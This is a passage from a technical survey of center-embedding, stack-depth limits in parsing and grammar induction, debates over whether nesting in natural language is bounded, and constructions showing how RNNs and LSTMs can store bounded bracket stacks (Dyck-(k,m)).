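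| Memory elements | Telephone | Newspaper, no punctuation | Newspaper, with punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 99.99 | 99.96 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99.97 |

The telephone figures are favourable partly because nearly 30 per cent of the sentences in that corpus are a single word. But even in the newspaper, four elements are enough for practically every sentence.

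Any phrase with material on both sides can take up one of these elements, even a two-word noun phrase, so counting elements is different from counting levels of clause embedding. About 35 per cent of the newspaper sentences need at least three elements without punctuation, while Karlsson's rate for clauses nested two deep is one sentence in 5,000. The agreement between "three or four elements" here and "three levels" in the corpus counts is therefore a coincidence.

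The number of elements a sentence needs also doesn't predict how hard people find it. Thirteen of the telephone sentences need five. In one, which is easy to understand, the speaker begins "So if there's no one else around" and explains that, given a chance to listen to something, they will turn it on. The harder sentence "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died" needs only three elements in a left-corner parser, even if each "the" counts as a separate word. Schuler and colleagues conclude that a limit on the stack does not explain why center-embedding is difficult. They suspect that one object relative clause inside another is hard because it is unusual, and add that speakers may avoid this structure because it can exhaust memory.

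A stack large enough to parse almost all English text is also large enough to parse some of the sentences that readers fail to understand in comprehension experiments. This is a serious problem for getting from step 2 to step 4 of the argument from limited memory.

The table shows that a parser with four elements could hold the right tree, but not that it could find it. Schuler and colleagues therefore trained a parser with that limit. It recovered about 84 per cent of the phrases in newspaper text, with similar precision. These results were comparable to those of parsers without a memory limit that used similar information. However, it kept up to 2,000 competing analyses at each point, each with its own four elements. A later model by van Schijndel, Exley and Schuler (2013), also with a shallow memory, matched the accuracy of a state-of-the-art parser on newspaper text.

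### Stack depth in other languages

In *Left-corner Transitions on Dependency Parsing*, Noji and Miyao (2014) extended the measurement to 18 languages. Their treebanks record only the links between words, so they designed a left-corner parser that builds links instead of phrases. When a link needs a word the parser has not yet read, the parser puts a placeholder on the stack and fills it in later. They ran this parser and two standard ones on the correct analyses and recorded the memory load after every action.

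The left-corner parser's load was three or less in at least 98 per cent of these records in every language except Arabic. Of the two standard parsers, the bottom-up one did well mainly in left-branching languages such as Japanese and Turkish, and the other needed noticeably more memory in Arabic, Hungarian and Japanese than in most languages. The left-corner parser was the most consistent of the three across languages, which is desirable in a model of readers who all have the same kind of memory.

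The 98 per cent is a share of recorded moments in parsing, not of sentences. The parser takes about two actions per word, so a 20-word sentence contributes about 40 of these moments. If the load exceeds three in 2 per cent of them, that is an average of 0.8 per sentence. Those moments could come from a few very deep sentences or, at the other extreme, from brief peaks in most sentences. A load of three is also weak evidence of nesting, because the parser may need to hold up to three items for a sentence with no center-embedding.

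Noji and Miyao tested whether the low memory loads were due to the languages or only to a parser that uses little memory. They randomly shuffled the words of each sentence, keeping the links between words and allowing none to cross. In many languages, the same parser needed clearly more memory for the shuffled sentences than for the real ones, so real word order evidently keeps the stack small. The difference was slight in Chinese and Hungarian.

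The shuffling does not show that memory for unfinished phrases is the cause, because many languages also tend to keep linked words close together, and an order that shortens the links usually reduces center-embedding. Noji and Miyao acknowledge that the two tendencies are not independent. They also left out all sentences with crossing links, so the comparison excludes constructions like the Dutch verb clusters.

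### Learning a grammar under a depth limit

If real sentences need little stack, limiting stack depth might help a learner as well as a parser. Computer scientists have tested this with grammar induction, in which a program works out a grammar from sentences without parse trees. The usual target is a probabilistic context-free grammar, which gives every rule a probability. These programs often settle on poor grammars, because a vast number of grammars fit the sentences fairly well.

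*Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2018) derives a depth-limited grammar from an ordinary one with no limit. It makes separate copies of each rule for each depth, and for phrases that are the left or the right part of a larger one. Depth goes up by one whenever a phrase is the left part of a phrase that is itself the right part of a larger one. In the sentence about the rat, for example, the relative clause is the right part of the first noun phrase, and "the cat the dog bit" is the left part of that relative clause.

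The program then adjusts the probability of every rule that splits a phrase c into a and b:

P′(c → a b) = P(c → a b) × h(a) × h(b) / h(c)

Here h is the probability that a phrase, at its depth and side, will reach words without exceeding the limit. Suppose that a noun phrase is one word with probability 0.6 and a longer phrase with probability 0.4, and that the longer phrase would exceed the limit. Then h for the noun phrase is 0.6, the longer version gets a probability of zero, and the one-word version gets 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

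The program learns by using the depth-limited grammar to sample a tree for each sentence. It then counts the rules in those trees, ignoring depth, and samples a new unlimited grammar based on the counts. It repeats both steps at least 500 times. The learned grammar has no depth limit because the limit applies only when the program assigns trees.

The program beat the best rival system in two of three comparisons. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of correct phrases the program finds with the share of its phrases that are correct. On speech to a child called Eve, with a limit of one element, the program scored 71.6 and the best rival 65.6, but assuming that every sentence branches to the right scored 76.3. On newspaper sentences, with a limit of two, the program scored 72.4 against 67.4 for sentences of up to ten words, and 60.5 against 60.9 for sentences of up to twenty.

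The rival systems differed in many other ways, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the limit. To measure that effect, Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Depth-bounding is effective*, built a version with a limit they could switch off. They ran it on newspaper sentences of up to twenty words, twenty times each with a limit of two, a limit of three and no limit. A limit of two gave significantly better scores than no limit (p = 0.017), and a limit of three gave a weaker trend in the same direction. They report the spread of scores but not the average gain.

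Scores varied widely from run to run. The depth limit made poor scores rarer, but the best runs without it did as well as the best runs with it. This is what one would expect if the limit mainly shrinks the search space. Jin and colleagues interpret the result similarly, suggesting that most poor solutions need deep trees.

The size of the limit also supports this conclusion. When punctuation is included, about 45 per cent of sentences in the newspaper treebank need more than two elements. The share is presumably lower among sentences of up to twenty words, but a limit of two elements must still rule out the correct tree for many of them.

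In the speech to Eve, about 5,000 of the roughly 14,000 sentences need more than one element. Yet on similar speech to another child, Adam, the program scored 63.2 with a limit of one element and 48.7 with a limit of two. The stricter limit probably helped because it pushed the program towards right-branching trees, which are usually correct in such speech. But the program was much better at finding noun phrases in the speech to Eve with a limit of two, scoring 85.1 per cent against 75.7. Jin and colleagues chose two as their maximum partly on psychological grounds and partly because it was the largest limit their hardware could handle with enough categories.

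One result does suggest that shallow structure is in the data. With no depth limit, the program gradually shifted toward trees of depth two, although a twenty-word sentence allows depths up to ten. But the random grammars it started from already tended toward depths of two and three, so the sentences only strengthened an existing tendency.

Neither study shows that children benefit from having small memories. The memory limit may do no more than shrink the search, and the studies didn't compare it with a restriction that excludes as many trees for reasons unrelated to memory.

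### How annotation and the choice of unit affect the count

All these depths depend on the conventions people followed when drawing the trees. Annotators of newspaper text attach a comma to the phrase on its left, so in "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, joined" the age has a comma on each side and counts as center-embedded. Removing punctuation raises the share of sentences that fit into three elements from 93.3 to 97.7 per cent. This difference has nothing to do with human memory, but it is as large as many of the effects researchers want to study.

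Annotators also leave many phrases flat, with three or more parts side by side, but these parsers need phrases with exactly two parts, so researchers have to choose how to split them. Schuler and colleagues split lists such as "coffee, tea or milk" to branch to the right, which takes little memory. They remove the silent gaps in relative clauses and record them in the phrase labels, so a gap takes up no extra memory, whereas Gibson's storage cost counts each one. They also point out that the telephone sentence with five elements would need only four if "there's" and the words after it formed a ready-made expression.

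Links between words leave even more choice about how to group the words into phrases. If b is linked to a on its left and to c on its right, the phrase could be ((a b) c) or (a (b c)), and the treebank's links don't determine which. Noji and Miyao resolve such cases with a fixed rule that attaches words as early as possible. Treebanks also differ in how they link the parts of phrases joined by "and".

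Researchers also chose the parser. They adopted the left-corner order, and then early attachment, because other parsers gave the wrong pattern of memory load. The parser's success with left- and right-branching sentences is therefore not independent evidence about people. The shuffled sentences are better evidence, because nobody adjusted the parser to make them require more memory.

The unit used to measure memory load has also changed. If each phrase is counted separately, a left-corner parser's load stays below about seven for most sentences people can understand, which matches Miller's estimate of memory span. Schuler and colleagues store an unfinished phrase and its missing part as a single chunk, arguing that the parser has already determined how the two are related. Most sentences then need no more than three or four chunks, which matches Cowan's estimate. Both units are defensible,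 but having two units and two estimates to choose from makes a match easier to find.

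## Whether a limit on use is a limit on the language

A parser with four memory elements can hold the right tree for nearly every sentence of newspaper English, and Karlsson found no sentence of degree 4 in any of seven languages. Computer scientists often summarise findings like these by writing that nesting in natural language is bounded. This could mean any of three things:

- **The grammar forbids deep nesting.** A string of words with clauses nested too deeply is not an English sentence, just as "the died rat the" is not.
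- **Speakers don't produce it.** Deeply nested sentences may be grammatical, but nobody says or writes them.
- **People can't process it unaided.** Someone who meets such a sentence can't work out its meaning in their head.

The sentences that a grammar allows, that people accept and that people use are not always the same. People accept some ungrammatical sentences, as the missing-verb illusion shows, and reject some grammatical ones, such as "The canoe floated down the river sank", meaning that the canoe that somebody floated down the river sank. That sentence has only one nested clause, so a shortage of memory is an unlikely reason for rejecting it. People also avoid some sentences they could accept, as German writers do with doubly nested relative clauses.

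The memory experiments mostly test how well people understand, rate or recall sentences written by someone else. They support the claim about unaided processing, though difficulty rises gradually and depends on the words. The claim about production also requires the assumption that people produce only what they could process in their heads. Miller and Chomsky assume something close to this, writing that deeply nested sentences go unused because they are equally hard for speaker and hearer. That is plausible for conversation, but a writer can look back at the beginning of a sentence and revise it. The claim about grammar requires a different assumption, that a grammar contains only what its users can process. Linguists have disagreed about this since the 1960s.

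### Knowing the rules without having the space

Chomsky (1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and a grammar that treated all of them as correct would poorly describe what English speakers know. On this view, failures on nested clauses are failures of performance, as false starts are. Hardt compares performance limits to friction, which makes the law of gravity hard to observe, and asks whether a language model without human limits might show competence more directly.

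*Finitary Models of Language Users* defends the distinction with an analogy to arithmetic. A person can know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still be unable to do many calculations mentally. Most adults can work out 7 × 12 in their heads, but very few can work out 4,738 × 9,264. They can do the second with pencil and paper, using rules they already knew, so it would be strange to say that they only know how to multiply small numbers.

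Miller and Chomsky compare two devices. One stores a complete grammar but has too little computing space to apply it to every sentence. The other was designed to understand exactly the sentences that the first can understand, and no others. The two behave identically until they get more memory. The device with the complete grammar then improves immediately, while the other has to be redesigned. Miller and Chomsky take it as known that memory aids help people without further instruction, and conclude that only the device with the complete grammar is a relevant model of a person.

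If the two devices do behave identically, as claimed, no test of unaided comprehension can show which one people resemble. Even conclusive evidence that everybody fails at nesting of degree 3 would fit both. The memory evidence is therefore neutral about the grammar, which is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a property of the language from it.

Tests with memory aids ought to be more informative, but their results are less clear than the analogy with long multiplication suggests. Pencil and paper make long multiplication routine, whereas written aids helped Freedle and Craun's participants only somewhat. An improvement would also be hard to interpret. Schools teach a procedure for long multiplication, but nobody teaches one for nested clauses, so participants with a pencil may invent a trick such as pairing the last noun with the first verb. Larkin and Burns's participants paired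 digits in the same order, even though lists of digits have no grammar.

The distinction between a limit on use and a limit on the language explains why a language might keep a construction that can overload its users. Nested clauses are useful when the nesting is shallow, and there is no reason for them to disappear just because deeper nesting causes trouble. Miller and Chomsky expect languages to develop ways of saying the same thing with less nesting. English speakers can replace "That the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious" with "It is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left", and "the cover that the book that John has has" with "John's book's cover". But speakers of a language whose grammar limited nesting would need such paraphrases just as much.

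### A grammar with the limit built in

Peter Reich's finite-state grammar of 1969 took the opposite position and put the limit into the grammar itself. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, defends Reich. Chomsky had argued that English is beyond any finite-state machine, and this argument depends on nested sentences being grammatical at every degree. Kornai replies that people's judgments don't support that premise. English speakers react in the same way to these two strings:

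- The boss editor authors the newspaper hired liked hates laughed.
- The boss editor authors the newspaper hired liked hates laughed cursed.

The first sentence has four subjects and four verbs once the missing articles are restored, so it is a sentence of degree 3. The second has one verb too many, which makes it ungrammatical by any account. If speakers can't tell the two apart, their reactions are not evidence that the first is grammatical.

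If people can't tell a nested sentence from an ungrammatical one, that is not evidence that the nested sentence is ungrammatical, because a device with the complete grammar but too little memory would fail too. Judgments of nested sentences also depend on how the experimenter asks for them. Kornai discusses the philosopher Robert Matthews's report that people typically reject "The editor authors the newspaper hired liked laughed" when they see it first, but accept it after seeing a version with "whom" and the missing article. Kornai recommends presenting sentences in random order among unrelated ones, and accepts that the boundary of a language will depend partly on the experimental technique.

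Kornai's main positive argument is parsimony, the principle that linguists should choose the weakest class of grammars that covers the data. English has infinitely many sentences even without center-embedding, since a speaker can keep adding names to "I have seen Tom, Dick and Harry". Finite-state grammars can describe this kind of repetition, as well as unlimited left- and right-branching, so they are enough if nested clauses don't require anything stronger.

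Kornai also argues that whatever the brain recognises must be finite-state, because a neuron can be modelled as a small finite-state machine and a finite collection of such machines is equivalent to one large one. This is true, but Miller and Chomsky also assume that the language user is finite. The same reasoning applies to every physical computer, yet programmers still find it useful to describe a program's stack as unlimited. *On Memory Limitations in Natural Language Processing* (Church and Szolovits, 1980) similarly proposes that a computationally simple device is enough to process natural language, which a defender of unlimited competence can accept.

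Kornai puts an upper limit of 10¹⁶ states on the size of the machine. This assumes that a language has at most 10,000 classes of words and that a speaker who stops anywhere in a grammatical sentence can finish it with at most four more words. Each state is then at most four steps from the end, with at most 10,000 possibilities at each step, and 10,000⁴ is 10¹⁶. Kornai thinks the true number of states is nearer 10,000. But the four-word assumption already limits nesting. It excludes sentences of degree 4, because a speaker who has got as far as "The rat the cat the dog the flea the mite" still needs five verbs. The figure therefore indicates how large a machine with this limit might be, but gives no reason to believe in the limit.

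### Whether unlimited nesting is a fact

Reich's opponents have a similar problem, because nobody has observed unlimited nesting. The usual argument for it is that speakers can lengthen a sentence, for instance by putting "I know that" in front of it. If they can do this to any sentence, there is no longest one, and the number of sentences is infinite.

In 2010 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz objected to this argument, whose conclusion they call the infinitude claim. The argument assumes that every sentence, even one with a million words, has a longer grammatical counterpart, but people have only observed that speakers can lengthen fairly short sentences. Anyone who doubts that there are infinitely many sentences will also doubt this assumption, so it can't serve as independent evidence.

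Kotowski and Härtl say this critique rests mainly on mathematical grounds. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) finds a related circular argument in the literature. Linguists say that languages are infinite because their grammars are recursive, meaning that rules can apply to their own output, and also that grammars must be recursive because languages are infinite. The paper concludes that infinity is a modelling choice. Pullum favours grammars that state conditions on individual sentences instead of generating them, and such a grammar can leave the number of sentences open. *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics* is sympathetic to doubts about infinity, but argues that Pullum draws theoretical consequences from this kind of grammar too quickly.

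Pullum and Scholz's objection is stronger for center-embedding than for length. People can follow several rounds of "I know that", so the generalisation about length at least starts from a fair number of observed cases. For center-embedding, the premise would be that every grammatical sentence of degree d has a grammatical counterpart of degree d + 1, but the observed cases stop after two or three steps. Still, the objection only removes an argument for unlimited nesting and does not show that nesting has a limit.

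Christiansen and MacDonald reject the division between competence and performance. In their 2009 usage-based account, people have only a learned ability to process sequences, and no separate grammar that permits unlimited nesting. Asking whether a sentence of degree 5 is grammatical is then the same as asking how well people cope with it. This removes the gap between processing and grammar, but because the ability fades gradually as nesting deepens, there is no fixed maximum depth for a formal proof to assume.

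### An infinite description of a finite set

Even if Reich was right, and even if English has only finitely many sentences, a grammar for an infinite language might still be the best description of English. Walter Savitch argued this in 1993, in *Why It Might Pay to Assume That Languages Are Infinite*.

For example, there are 23,714 correctly nested strings of round brackets with at most 20 characters, counting the empty string. Someone could list them, or could write the rule that replaces X with ( X ) X or with nothing and add "up to 20 characters". Although the rule generates infinitely many strings and the limit discards most of them, the rule and limit together are much shorter than the list. They also show what the strings have in common, and raising the limit to 22 means changing one number.

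Savitch's point weakens Kornai's appeal to parsimony, because Savitch and Kornai measure simplicity differently. Kornai prefers the weakest class of grammars, which favors a finite-state grammar. If simplicity means a short description, an unlimited grammar with a separate limit may be simpler, and Miller and Chomsky also describe the language user this way. A short description need not be the one in people's heads, but its existence means that a limit on the sentences does not by itself justify putting the limit in the grammar.

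### Chomsky's self-embedding theorem

The formal consequence of a depth limit is much clearer than its psychological status. It rests on a theorem that Chomsky published in 1959. A context-free grammar is self-embedding if some symbol A can expand, in one or more steps, into

u A v

where neither u nor v is empty. The symbol then contains a copy of itself with material on both sides. The bracket rule does this, because X becomes ( X ) X. Chomsky proved that a context-free language is beyond finite-state machines if and only if every context-free grammar for it is self-embedding. Hunter (2020), in *The Chomsky Hierarchy*, explains the property in terms of substitution. In the language of strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's, "aabb" can always replace the "ab" inside it, and the result is still in the language.

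The word "every" is essential. *Finitary Models of Language Users* gives a grammar with three rules:

S → a S
S → S b
S → c

The grammar with the rules S → aS, S → Sb and S → c is self-embedding, since S can become aS and then aSb. It generates any number of a's, then a c, then any number of b's. Because the two numbers are independent, a finite-state machine with two working states can recognise the language. Finding center-embedding in one grammar of English therefore doesn't prove that no finite-state machine can recognise English.

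With a depth limit, a grammar without self-embedding always exists for brackets. One can write it by giving X a separate copy for each depth. For round brackets at most two deep, the rules are:

X₀ → ( X₁ ) X₀, or nothing
X₁ → ( X₂ ) X₁, or nothing
X₂ → nothing

X₀ and X₁ can still repeat, but only at the right-hand end of their own expansions, so the grammar is not self-embedding and the language is finite-state. The same method works for any fixed depth and any number of bracket types. The language remains infinite, because a string such as ()()() can be extended indefinitely without exceeding depth 1.

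Miller and Chomsky describe a more general procedure. It takes a context-free grammar and a number m, and produces a finite device that can find the structure of every sentence whose degree of self-embedding is at most m. The original proof covers a restricted class of grammars, but that class includes a grammar for every context-free language. The procedure limits self-embedding rather than nesting in general, but deep enough nesting always includes self-embedding, because a grammar has finitely many symbols and a long enough chain of nested phrases must repeat one of them.

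A depth limit makes these languages finite-state, but a finite-state language can have a grammar with unlimited self-embedding, as the example with a, b and c shows. Corpus counts cannot settle whether English is finite-state, because any corpus is a finite set of sentences and a finite-state machine can recognise any finite set by storing the whole list.

### The machine for Dyck-(2,2)

Dyck-(2,2) is the language of brackets of two types with at most two open at once. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs* presents a finite-state machine for this language as a diagram in which each state is a possible stack. The table below gives the same machine, with R for an open round bracket, S for an open square one, and the most recently opened bracket on the right. A dash means the machine rejects the string.

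| State | Reads ( | Reads [ | Reads ) | Reads ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | R | S | – | – |
| R | RR | RS | empty | – |
| S | SR | SS | – | empty |
| RR | – | – | R | – |
| RS | – | – | – | R |
| SR | – | – | S | – |
| SS | – | – | – | S |

The machine starts in the empty state and accepts a string if it ends in that state. It can also check agreement between subjects and verbs if a pair of round brackets stands for a singular subject and its verb, and a pair of square brackets for a plural subject and its verb. On "The rat the cats chase dies", the machine goes from empty to R at "rat", to RS at "cats", back to R at "chase" and to empty at "dies". On "The rat the cats chases die", it stops at "chases", because a singular verb can't close a plural subject.

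With k types of bracket, there are k possible stacks of one item, k² of two items, and so on. A depth limit of m therefore gives

1 + k + k² + ... + kᵐ

states, plus one for rejected strings. No smaller machine will do, because each stack needs its own sequence of closing brackets and therefore its own state.

| Types of bracket | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
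| 10 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| 100,000 | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁰ |

The last row treats every word in a large vocabulary as its own type of bracket. Agreement requires far fewer types, but a reader has to remember which noun still needs a verb, not only whether it is singular.

### Hierarchy inside a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine can track more than which words follow which, although people sometimes take the term to mean only that. The states of the machine for Dyck-(2,2), for example, are stacks, and its transitions push and pop. After "The rat the cats chase", it predicts a singular verb to agree with "rat", although "cats" is the nearer noun. Hunter makes the related point that finite-state grammars assign trees to their sentences, as context-free grammars do, but the finite-state trees branch in only one direction.

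We also can't tell much about what kind of memory a language needs from knowing that it is finite-state. Crossed dependencies, like those in Dutch verb clusters, need a queue, and a queue of at most two items has the same seven possible contents as the stack. The machine would handle crossed brackets instead of nested ones if only two rows of the table were changed, so that state RS accepts ) and moves to S, and state SR accepts ] and moves to R. Without a depth limit, nested brackets are context-free and crossed brackets are not. A limit makes both finite-state, and their machines then differ only in their transitions.

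The class of finite-state languages is also too broad to explain how anyone learns a language. Kornai calculates that a child who had to reconstruct a language's finite-state machine by asking whether particular strings were sentences would need at least 10¹² questions, even after hearing a representative sample of 10,000 sentences, while a lifetime allows about a million. Kornai concludes that natural languages must be only part of the finite-state class, so a learner needs some further restriction on the machine.

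The table of states loses generality. A square bracket can open and close again when the stack is empty, when it holds R and when it holds S, and the table records each case separately, while the grammar for unlimited brackets needs only one rule for all of them. With 100,000 bracket types and a depth limit of three, the machine would need about ten billion copies of the same fact.

The machine is so large because it gives every possible stack its own state, not because depth is limited. The grammar with a separate symbol for each depth has the same limit but needs only m(k + 1) + 1 rules, counting each option as a rule. For 100,000 types and depth three, that is 300,004 rules, while the machine needs about 10¹⁵ states. A recurrent network, unlike the machine, can store the items of a stack in separate parts of its state.

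## How a recurrent network can store a bounded stack

Storing the items of a stack separately saves a lot of space. If each item in a three-item stack can be any of 100,000 types, the stack has about 10¹⁵ possible contents, but three 17-bit numbers are enough to record any of them. Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that a recurrent network can store such a stack in almost as little space. Earlier results had not settled this, partly because they relied on very different assumptions about what a network's state can hold.

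### Unlimited and limited precision

In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a simple RNN can do anything a Turing machine can, which means anything a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory can do. According to *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018), the proof has the network simulate a machine with two unlimited stacks. A single number can hold a whole stack of zeros and ones. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, give the rule that pushes a zero onto a stack stored as the number g:

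g becomes g/4 + 1/4

The number encoding the stack starts at 0 and becomes 0.25 after one push, 0.3125 after two and 0.328125 after three. Each step is a quarter the size of the one before, so the network needs more and more digits to tell the stacks apart. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number runs out of precision after roughly 15 pushes. The 1992 proof also allows the network to read the whole input and then compute for any length of time, while a language model updates its state once per word and must predict the next word immediately.

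With limited precision and one update per word, a simple RNN is only a finite-state machine. Weiss and colleagues show that an LSTM can do more by using parts of its memory as counters. A counter is enough for one type of bracket, since the network can add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. With two types, the network also has to remember the order of the open brackets, which counters can't do in general. Weiss and colleagues note that a machine with counters can't recognise palindromes, in which the second half mirrors the first.

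Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, compare networks by how many bits their states can hold after n symbols. They simplify the networks by pushing every squashing function, such as σ, to its extreme values. The simple RNN then holds a constant number of bits, and the LSTM holds a number proportional to log n. An unlimited stack with two types of bracket needs n bits, because n opening brackets can form 2ⁿ different stacks. Storing 100 opening brackets therefore takes 100 bits, while a counter that has reached 100 holds about 7. An LSTM can have several counters, but because their number is fixed, their total memory still grows only in proportion to log n. Among the recurrent networks compared in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), only those with an added external stack have n bits of memory.

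These results rule out an unlimited stack in an ordinary recurrent network with limited precision, but they allow a bounded one. A depth limit makes the bracket language finite-state, and researchers already knew how to build any finite-state machine into a simple RNN, though the networks could be very large. The most direct method uses one unit (one number in the network's state) for each pair of a machine state and an input symbol. In 1995, Piotr Indyk found a method that needs fewer units. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) gives that number as proportional to the number of symbols times the square root of the number of states. For 10¹⁵ states, the square root alone is over 30 million.

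Indyk's method is the best possible for finite-state machines in general, because some of them need that many units. A construction can use fewer units for this machine only by exploiting the fact that its states are stacks.

### What "generating" a language means

Dyck-(k,m) generalizes Dyck-(2,2) to k types of bracket, with at most m brackets open at once. Hewitt and colleagues add an end marker to every string because a language model must also predict when a string ends.

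They assume that each unit has a fixed number of bits, p, regardless of the string's length, the number of bracket types or the depth of nesting. This is stricter than the assumptions behind the LSTM's counters, which need more bits as they count higher. It also prevents the network from storing a deeper stack in the same unit by using more digits.

The function σ in a simple RNN normally approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. A computer with limited precision rounds values very close to 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1, so Hewitt and colleagues define σ(x) as exactly 1 when x is at least some number β, and exactly 0 when x is at most −β. Without this rounding, a stored 1 could shrink a little at every word, and the network would lose a bracket that stayed open long enough.

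A language model gives even illegal symbols some probability, so Hewitt and colleagues use a threshold ε to separate legal symbols from illegal ones. In their definition, a network generates a language if, for some ε above zero, the language consists of exactly those strings in which every symbol, including the end marker, has a probability of at least ε given the symbols before it. The threshold applies to single symbols because the probability of a whole string falls towards zero as the string gets longer.

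When a network generates a language, its state must determine which symbols can legally come next at every point in the string, whereas a machine that recognises the language only has to accept or reject the string at the end.

### Two copies of the stack in a simple RNN

Hewitt and colleagues represent a stack by dividing the state into m slots of k numbers each. An opening bracket of type i is stored as a 1 in position i of its slot and 0s elsewhere in the slot, and an empty slot contains only zeros. The top of the stack is always in slot 1. A push moves the contents of every slot down one slot and writes the new bracket into slot 1. A pop moves everything up one slot, which discards the contents of slot 1.

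Multiplying the state by a suitable matrix can produce either movement. But a simple RNN multiplies its state by the same matrix W at every step, so it can't use one matrix for pushes and another for pops. The construction therefore doubles the state. One half holds the stack after a push, the other half holds it after a pop, and the unused half contains only zeros.

At each step, W reads both halves and calculates two candidates, the stack moved down for the push half and the stack moved up for the pop half. The current symbol then determines which candidate survives. Suppose that an entry u, which is 0 or 1, has just moved to its new place. W has multiplied it by 2β, and the constant term b subtracts β. In the half that should be empty, the input term U xₜ subtracts a further 2β. The results are:

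half to keep: σ(2βu − β) = u

half to erase: σ(2βu − 3β) = 0

In the first line, the input to σ is β or −β, so the entry is unchanged. In the second line, the input is −β or −3β, so the result is 0 in both cases. If the symbol is an opening bracket, the input term also adds 2β at the right position in slot 1, which writes the new bracket. The network has 2mk units.

### Gates in place of a second copy

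An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from word to word, a cell state c and a hidden state h. It updates them by the rules

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

where the multiplication is entry by entry. The candidate c̃ contains new material. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. They control how much of the old cell state remains, how much of the candidate enters and how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state. The function tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1.

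In this construction, the bottom of the stack stays in slot 1 and items do not move between slots. The cell state holds the whole stack, and the hidden state holds only the top item. To push a bracket, the network places a copy for every slot in the candidate but opens the input gate only at the first free slot. To pop, it closes the forget gate at the slot holding the top item, which erases that item.

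The gates can locate the top of the stack because its slot is the only one in the hidden state that isn't empty. Suppose the top is in slot 3 and the network reads an opening bracket, which belongs in slot 4. Hewitt and colleagues set the weights so that the input gate adds three contributions for each slot, shown here without their common scale factor.

| Slot | From the position of the top | From the opening bracket | Constant | Sum | Gate |
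|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The scale factor is large enough for σ to turn 0.5 into 1 and −0.5 into 0. Slot 1 has different weights because its gate must open when the stack is empty and stay closed otherwise. The forget gate works similarly. It starts at 1.5 and loses 1 if the slot is the top of the stack and another 1 if the symbol is a closing bracket, so it closes only when both are true.

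The output gate is harder to design because it must expose the new top of the stack using only the previous hidden state and the current symbol. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by cases. For example, if the top was in slot 3 and the symbol is a closing bracket, the new top must be in slot 2.

The LSTM has mk units, half as many as the simple RNN. But each LSTM unit carries two numbers, one in c and one in h, so both networks carry 2mk numbers from word to word.

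### Six brackets in the slots

The sentence "The rat the cats the dog bites chase dies" has degree 2. Writing singular noun-verb pairs as round brackets and plural pairs as square brackets turns it into ( [ ] ). The table shows both networks with three slots each, listed from 1 to 3. R and S are open round and square brackets, and a dash is an empty slot.

| Word | Bracket | RNN, push half | RNN, pop half | LSTM, cell state | LSTM, hidden state |
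|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rat | ( | R – – | – – – | R – – | R – – |
| cats | [ | S R – | – – – | R S – | – S – |
| dog | ( | R S R | – – – | R S R | – – R |
| bites | ) | – – – | S R – | R S – | – S – |
| chase | ] | – – – | R – – | R – – | R – – |
| dies | ) | – – – | – – – | – – – | – – – |

After each bracket, the network calculates a score for every possible next symbol and converts the scores into probabilities. An opening bracket gets a high score if slot m is empty, and the end marker gets one if every slot is empty. A closing bracket gets a high score if the top item is an opening bracket of the same type.

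After "cats", the two opening brackets and the closing square bracket are legal, and each gets a probability of about a third. After "dog", the stack is full, so the closing round bracket gets nearly all the probability. After "dies", the legal symbols are the two opening brackets and the end marker. Hewitt and colleagues set the threshold at 1/(2(k + 1)), which is a sixth for two types of bracket. For 100,000 types, it is about 1 in 200,000, so a correct closing bracket can pass the test even if its probability is tiny.

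### A shorter code for each bracket

A slot with one position for every type of bracket wastes space. With 100,000 types, it has 99,999 zeros and a single 1. A binary code for k types needs only log₂ k positions, rounded up, which is 17 for 100,000 types.

But the network also has to read the code, which it can only do by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the codes for two types are 01 and 11. The obvious weights for detecting 01 are 0 and 1, but they give both codes a score of 1.

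Hewitt and colleagues solve this by storing each code followed by its opposite, with 0s and 1s swapped. The code 01 becomes 0110, and 11 becomes 1100. If the network uses 0110 as its weights, the score is the number of positions in which the original code matches 01, which is 2 for 01 and 1 for 11. In general, the score is ⌈log k⌉ for the right type and at least one less for any other.

Each slot also has ⌈log k⌉ − 1 entries with a constant value, which the network uses to subtract the same amount from every score. The right type then scores 1 and every other type scores 0 or less. A slot has 3⌈log k⌉ − 1 units in all, so the two networks need:

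simple RNN: 2m(3⌈log k⌉ − 1) = 6m⌈log k⌉ − 2m units

LSTM: m(3⌈log k⌉ − 1) = 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units

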